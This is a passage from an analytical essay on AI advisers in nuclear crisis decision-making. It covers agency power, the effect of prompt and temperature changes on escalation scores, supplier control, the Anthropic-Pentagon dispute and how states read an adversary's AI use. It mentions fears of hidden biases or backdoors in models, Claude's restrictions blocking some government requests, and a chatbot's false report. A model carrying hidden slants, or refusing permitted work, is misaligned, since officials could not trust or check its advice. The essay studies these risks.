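Chivvis and Kavanagh argue that AI advisers could shift power between agencies. They expect the best-funded agencies to build the most capable systems, and each system to reflect its developers' biases. If the Pentagon had the best adviser, the Pentagon's assumptions would carry more weight in a crisis meeting than the State Department's. A diplomat who disagreed might have to dispute an analysis that nobody at the State Department could reproduce.

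Their 2024 argument needs some adjustment because agencies now buy many of their models from companies. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes plans to put commercial models such as Grok on the Pentagon's classified networks. The State Department can buy commercial models too.

The Pentagon's advantage would then come from what it adds to the model. Its strategy cites two decades of data from military and intelligence operations and calls for installing new models within 30 days of their public release. A smaller department may struggle to match that. Chivvis and Kavanagh give no example of an AI adviser shifting power in this way, but control of the analysis has shifted power before. McNamara's civilian staff used systems analysis to challenge the armed services on military questions.

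### Setting the level of caution

Whoever configures an AI adviser can also affect how readily it recommends force. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether users without technical skill could make a model less aggressive. They adapted an earlier war game in which one model plays eight countries for 14 days and chooses from 27 actions. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They used Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to escalate easily.

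One change lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The others added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. The table shows the average escalation score per country over ten games with each setting.

| Setting | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
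| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Asked the model to balance its goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The countries took nuclear action about six times in the ten games with the original settings, and never when the instructions included a request for ways to de-escalate. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

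The results come from one small model, and larger ones may respond differently. The game also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that some escalation is desirable, and they want users to adjust a model to their needs.

That flexibility is useful, but it also gives power to whoever writes the instructions. An official could ask a model to look for ways to show resolve as easily as for ways to de-escalate. Elbaum and Panter did not test this, but League and Dawson's border crisis suggests that such an instruction can matter a great deal. A president who saw only the model's recommendation could mistake an agency's preference for a finding about the adversary.

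A more cautious adviser isn't necessarily more accurate, either, since it might play down a real threat, as Kent's board did in 1962.

Lowering a model's sampling temperature can also mislead staff. The model gives its most likely answer more often, so one that was inclined to recommend a strike would probably do so more consistently. This also removes much of the variation between runs that could have warned staff that the model was unsure.

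### What suppliers and politicians control

The company that trains a model makes many choices before an agency writes any instructions. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that was meant to control some of those choices through purchasing. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies how to carry it out. Models must be ideologically neutral, answer truthfully, and indicate uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

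Parts of this would help anyone trying to find an AI adviser's hidden assumptions. Agencies must ask suppliers for their acceptable use policies and for documents summarising the model, including its training and known risks. They may also ask for the supplier's system prompts, the kinds of answers its filters block, and any changes it made to satisfy a foreign government. But Vought only encourages agencies to apply these rules to national security systems, which are the most likely to advise leaders in a nuclear crisis.

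Somebody also has to decide what counts as neutral. If a model concludes that the president's threats have frightened an adversary into arming, an official might report the answer as partisan. A supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The requirement to be truthful should protect the answer, but a nervous supplier might still make its next model vaguer on the subject.

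The Pentagon's strategy has its own version of these rules. It rejects models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and it orders tests of objectivity. Such tests will be hard to design for questions about an adversary's intentions, because the right answer is usually unknown. The strategy also requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use".

That requirement was central to a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute developed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused to drop those two restrictions.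 In February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The Pentagon then designated it a supply chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. The district court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, but in September a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not the company's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain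 risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Neither of the disputed restrictions would have stopped Claude from assessing an adversary's intentions. But the evidence in the case helps show how much a supplier can control. A Pentagon memorandum warned of a "black box" with possible hidden biases or backdoors. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it was in use. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also tested each new model before approving it. Anthropic therefore influenced the models mainly through how it trained each version.

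Users can easily notice when training leads a model to refuse a task. Stanciuc reports that, according to the appeals court, Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. In one 2025 case, the CDC, a public health agency, was using a commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A slant in how a model interprets Chinese troop movements would be much harder to notice, because the answer would look like any other. Tests before approval might miss it too, especially if nobody had put it there deliberately.

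Supporters of the Pentagon worry more about losing control of a tool the military depends on. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a reasonable concern in a crisis, when there may be no time to negotiate. But political leaders can cause the same disruption. After Trump's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI.

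### Would rival advisers expose the bias?

Human advisers have interests too, and presidents know it. A president who hears the head of the Air Force recommend an air strike can allow for where the advice comes from. The interests behind an AI adviser's assessment may not be apparent, but staff can examine it in a way they can't examine a general, by running it again with another agency's instructions.

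Suppose the Pentagon's adviser gives a 70% chance that an adversary will back down, and the State Department's gives 40%. Staff could swap the two agencies' instructions and documents to find out why:

| | Pentagon's documents | State Department's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's instructions | 70% | 65% |
| State Department's instructions | 45% | 40% |

If changing the documents moved the estimate by 5 points and changing the instructions moved it by 25, the officials would know that they mainly needed to argue about the instructions.

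Rival advisers would help less with mistakes that every agency shares. Averaging the three forecasts for mid-1961 would have given 133 Soviet missiles, at least five times the actual number. Rival AI advisers could have the same problem, since even models from different companies share many of their errors.

Better evidence did more than rivalry to end the missile gap. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Stoertz, who worked on the estimates, recalls that the United States could not search the Soviet Union by satellite until after the change of administration in 1961.

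A joint team had come close to the truth earlier. According to a declassified history released by the Department of Defense, a group from the Army, Navy, Air Force, CIA and National Security Agency first met in February 1960 and by April had concluded that the Soviet Union had only one operational site for intercontinental missiles. The agreed estimate had projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960. This is only one case, and the finding did not end the disagreement, but it suggests that agencies might learn more by examining the same evidence together than by comparing the results of separate AI advisers.

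Agencies may not want to cooperate, because if an adviser gives a department influence, its officials have a reason to keep the instructions to themselves. A president could order them to attach the instructions to every assessment and have the White House's national security staff do the swapping. Those staff don't buy weapons or run embassies, but they work for the president, so they may set up their own version to favour what the president already wants to do.

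## Misreading an adversary whose use of AI advice is unknown

An American president's staff can swap the instructions of their own AI advisers to see what an estimate depends on, but they can't do this with an AI adviser in Beijing or Moscow. They may not know whether a foreign leader has one. If an adversary disperses its missile launchers, the order could reflect the leader's own plans, sensible AI advice, or an AI's mistake.

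The false AI-generated report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 could have caused this kind of confusion. If American forces had boarded the ship, Chinese leaders would have seen them search for nuclear components that weren't there. They might well have concluded that Washington had invented a pretext, because few governments would suspect a chatbot's error first.

AI advice can cause misperception even if it improves the judgment of the government using it. Observers interpret a state's moves partly by how it has behaved before. If an AI adviser changes how the state behaves and observers don't know about it, the state's past behaviour becomes a less reliable guide, whether the change is for better or worse.

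### A Chinese decision process run by a machine

In their workshop on a blockade of Taiwan, Chivvis and Kavanagh asked the experts to imagine receiving intelligence that China had put an AI system deep into its decision-making and removed the human from it. They suggested that a government might do this and deliberately reveal it to show it was committed to escalating. A threat is easier to believe if the leader who made it can no longer call it off, which political scientists call tying one's hands.

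The experts found it very hard to interpret China's intentions, because they couldn't tell whether a machine or a person had chosen each move. Signalling also became harder. If the United States pulled back a warship as a gesture, it would not know whether any person in Beijing had noticed.

Chivvis and Kavanagh connect this to Jervis's observation that people see other states' actions as more centralised, coordinated and intentional than they are. Officials who think AI is very accurate may assume that whatever a rival's system did was intended, although a malfunction could explain a reckless move just as well.

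This scenario goes well beyond AI advice, because a leader who only consults a machine can still answer the telephone, notice a gesture and change course. But the workshop's experts had intelligence that the Chinese system existed, whereas an AI adviser might leave no visible trace. Even a spy who discovered one would have to find out how often the leader followed its advice.

### Experiments on weapons, launch systems and advice

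Researchers have tested how people react to an adversary's AI, but mostly to AI that fires weapons. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, ran two survey experiments on American national security experts. In one, a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more warranted if the weapon used AI than if only humans operated it.

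Chivvis and Kavanagh cite this as evidence that people read intention into a machine's actions. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the experts were judging an accident. The experts may have blamed the rival for using a weapon it couldn't control, which would be reasonable even if they understood the rival's intentions correctly.

The other experiment did concern AI advice, but to the experts' own side. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. If foreign officials react the same way, AI advice might make them slower to act on both false and real alarms. The result doesn't show how Americans would interpret a rival that relied on such advice.

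Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) studied automated launch in *Delegating Destruction*. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch decision. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO attack.

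Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment on two samples of the public and then on members of Parliament. The table shows how the automated threat changed people's answers compared with the ordinary one.

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would carry out its threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
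| Support for using force despite the threat | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by accident | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the ordinary one. The wording may have contributed to this difference, because it stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line for the other two samples. They also showed each MP both versions in random order, which makes better use of a small sample but lets the MPs see what the researchers are comparing.

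The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, and that this made backing down more attractive. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented threat would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

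A later essay, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), says in a summary near its start that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Only the first sample clearly showed both effects.

Neither team tested a rival leader who takes AI advice, and the results of such a test are hard to predict. An automated launch system makes a threat more believable by taking the choice away from the leader. An AI adviser leaves the leader free to back down, so boasting that it had recommended a nuclear strike would not add credibility in the same way. Participants might also be more forgiving if a leader had followed bad advice than if a machine had fired by itself, or less forgiving because the leader could have refused.

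In both versions of the Estonia scenario, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed what Putin had ordered. In a real crisis, leaders would probably have to interpret a move without such confirmation.

### What one alarming move reveals

Suppose American analysts think there is a 20% chance that a rival is hostile, meaning it is planning to attack. Then the rival disperses its missile launchers. The analysts believe a hostile rival would do this 80% of the time and a peaceful one only 5% of the time.

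In 100 such crises, 20 rivals would be hostile, and 16 of them would disperse their launchers. Of the 80 peaceful rivals, 4 would do the same. So 16 of the 20 rivals that dispersed their launchers would be hostile, and analysts who see a dispersal should raise their estimate that the rival is hostile from 20% to 80%.

But the peaceful rivals might have an AI adviser that sometimes mistakes a routine American exercise for preparations to attack. If its advice leads them to disperse their launchers 20% of the time, 16 peaceful rivals would do so, the same number as among the hostile rivals. The chance that a rival that disperses its launchers is hostile would then be only 50%, even though the analysts would see the same satellite photographs.

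The 20% figure is invented, but the mechanism is plausible. CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems that influence decisions, even indirectly, could trigger escalation if they fail. It also notes that making a system more robust against one kind of failure can make another worse.

A wrong guess about the rival's adviser can do harm in either direction. Suppose the president can raise the alert level or hold back. Raising it against a peaceful rival does 20 points of harm, because it may frighten that rival into a real confrontation. Holding back against a hostile rival does 10 points, because American forces will be less prepared. The right choice does no harm. The table shows the expected harm after the alarming move.

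| | Rival has no faulty adviser (80% chance it is hostile) | Rival follows a faulty adviser (50% chance it is hostile) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alert level | 4 | 10 |
| Hold back | 8 | 5 |

A president who doesn't realize that an adversary's alarming move came from a faulty AI adviser will raise the alert level, which doubles the expected harm from 5 points to 10. A president who wrongly blames a faulty adviser for the move will hold back, which also doubles the expected harm, from 4 points to 8. It is therefore no safer to assume that every alarming move might be a computer error than to assume that none is.

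Good advice can mislead observers too. If an accurate adviser led peaceful leaders to disperse their launchers only 2% of the time, the probability that a leader who dispersed them was hostile would rise to about 91%. Analysts who didn't know about the adviser would still estimate 80%.

A hostile leader could also use an adviser to hide the plan. Without an adviser, 4 of the 20 hostile rivals leave their launchers in place, as do 76 of the 80 peaceful ones. A rival that leaves its launchers in place therefore has a 5% chance of being hostile. If advice cut the share of hostile leaders who disperse their launchers from 80% to 40%, that chance would rise to about 14%. Analysts who didn't know about the advice would underestimate the danger.

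### Uncertainty about advisers is not new

States have always had to guess who was behind an adversary's actions. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft without Moscow's permission. Some of Kennedy's advisers thought the Soviet leadership had ordered the attack to escalate the crisis, but Kennedy did not retaliate. The same day, an American aircraft strayed into Soviet airspace. Khrushchev did not retaliate either, but he complained to Kennedy that the Soviets could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber.

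Not all the uncertainty about a rival's AI is new, because a foreign leader's human advisers can also be ignorant, frightened or dishonest, and outsiders seldom know which of them the leader trusts. AI advice could even make a government easier to read if it replaced an erratic adviser with a consistent one.

AI could still make the problem worse because a government may replace its models every few months, whereas diplomats can study a foreign minister for years. What a rival had learned about the old model's tendencies might not apply to the new one.

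The errors could also look more deliberate. In October 1962, a single aircraft crew or group of officers acted differently from the rest of its side, which gave the other side a clue that something had gone wrong. If a rival's navy, missile forces and foreign ministry all used the same model, one error could make all three act alarmed on the same day. That would look like a coordinated plan, and Jervis thought people were already too ready to see one.

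Observers might have a new advantage if they can test an adversary's model themselves. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, so American analysts could run one and see how it interprets an American military exercise. But they wouldn't have the secret reports and instructions that Chinese officials had given their own copy, and both can change the answer a great deal.

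### Would it help to disclose the adviser?

On the figures above, a president who thinks the rival is equally likely to have the faulty adviser or not should infer a 62% chance of hostility from the alarming move. The better choice is then to hold back, with an expected harm of 6.2 points. A president who knew whether the rival had the faulty adviser could make the better choice in each case, which would reduce the average expected harm to 4.6 points.

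A peaceful government might want to reassure its rival by explaining how it uses AI and who checks the results. But a hostile government would want to give the same reassurance. If it benefits when the United States holds back, it has a reason to blame its launchers' movements on a faulty AI adviser, whether or not it has one. As in Fearon's argument about private information, the United States would learn nothing from the statement alone.

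A government could also bluff by exaggerating the machine's role to make a threat more frightening. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a claim to have automated nuclear launch could work even if the target thought it was probably false, as long as there was some chance it was true. They suggest a government could support the claim with a test or with public or private statements. It might also prefer to stay ambiguous, as Washington does about whether it would defend Taiwan.

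Even an honest explanation might make a rival angrier if it blamed an AI adviser. Experts in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's study were less forgiving of an accident when AI was involved. Honest governments also have good reasons to keep their AI advisers secret, because an enemy that knows which model a leader's staff use can look for ways to feed that model misleading reports.

Sending dispersed missile launchers back to their bases would be more convincing than explaining why they were dispersed. The government would give up the protection of dispersal, and the other side could check this by satellite. A hostile government could still do it as a trick, but it would have to leave its missiles more exposed just before its own attack.

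### What Washington and Beijing have said

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI repeatedly in 2026, but their public statements barely mention AI advice. The two countries had already reached a non-binding agreement in November 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call it a valuable first step.

After President Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that when Xi Jinping came to Washington in September, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology. But the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related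 incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that the leaders had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that neither side should launch a major military operation without involving a human.

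Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. Like the 2024 agreement, the understanding leaves a president free to follow an AI's recommendation. Nothing in Bessent's account would require the president to tell Beijing that an AI had contributed to the decision.

The commitments cover only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, which Shanahan describes as the culmination of a complex process. They apply least to planning and intelligence analysis, where the use of AI is spreading fastest. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon's AI work currently gives both a higher priority than nuclear operations, and that the Pentagon used AI for both in its operations in Iran.

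Governments have an understandable reason to leave AI advice out of agreements on military AI. Chivvis and Kavanagh want the United States and China to agree on acceptable uses of military AI, with some way to check compliance. A ban on AI advice would be even harder to check than a ban on automated launch, because an official can consult a language model on a laptop, and neither government would want inspectors to examine how its leader receives intelligence.

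The incident channel could be more useful than another promise about human control. If both governments counted a military move based on faulty AI advice as an incident, either could use the channel to report the mistake while reversing the move. But officials can report only what they know. If Beijing had asked about the operation against the Chinese ship before anyone in charge knew of the chatbot's part in it, American officials could have honestly answered that it was based on ordinary intelligence.
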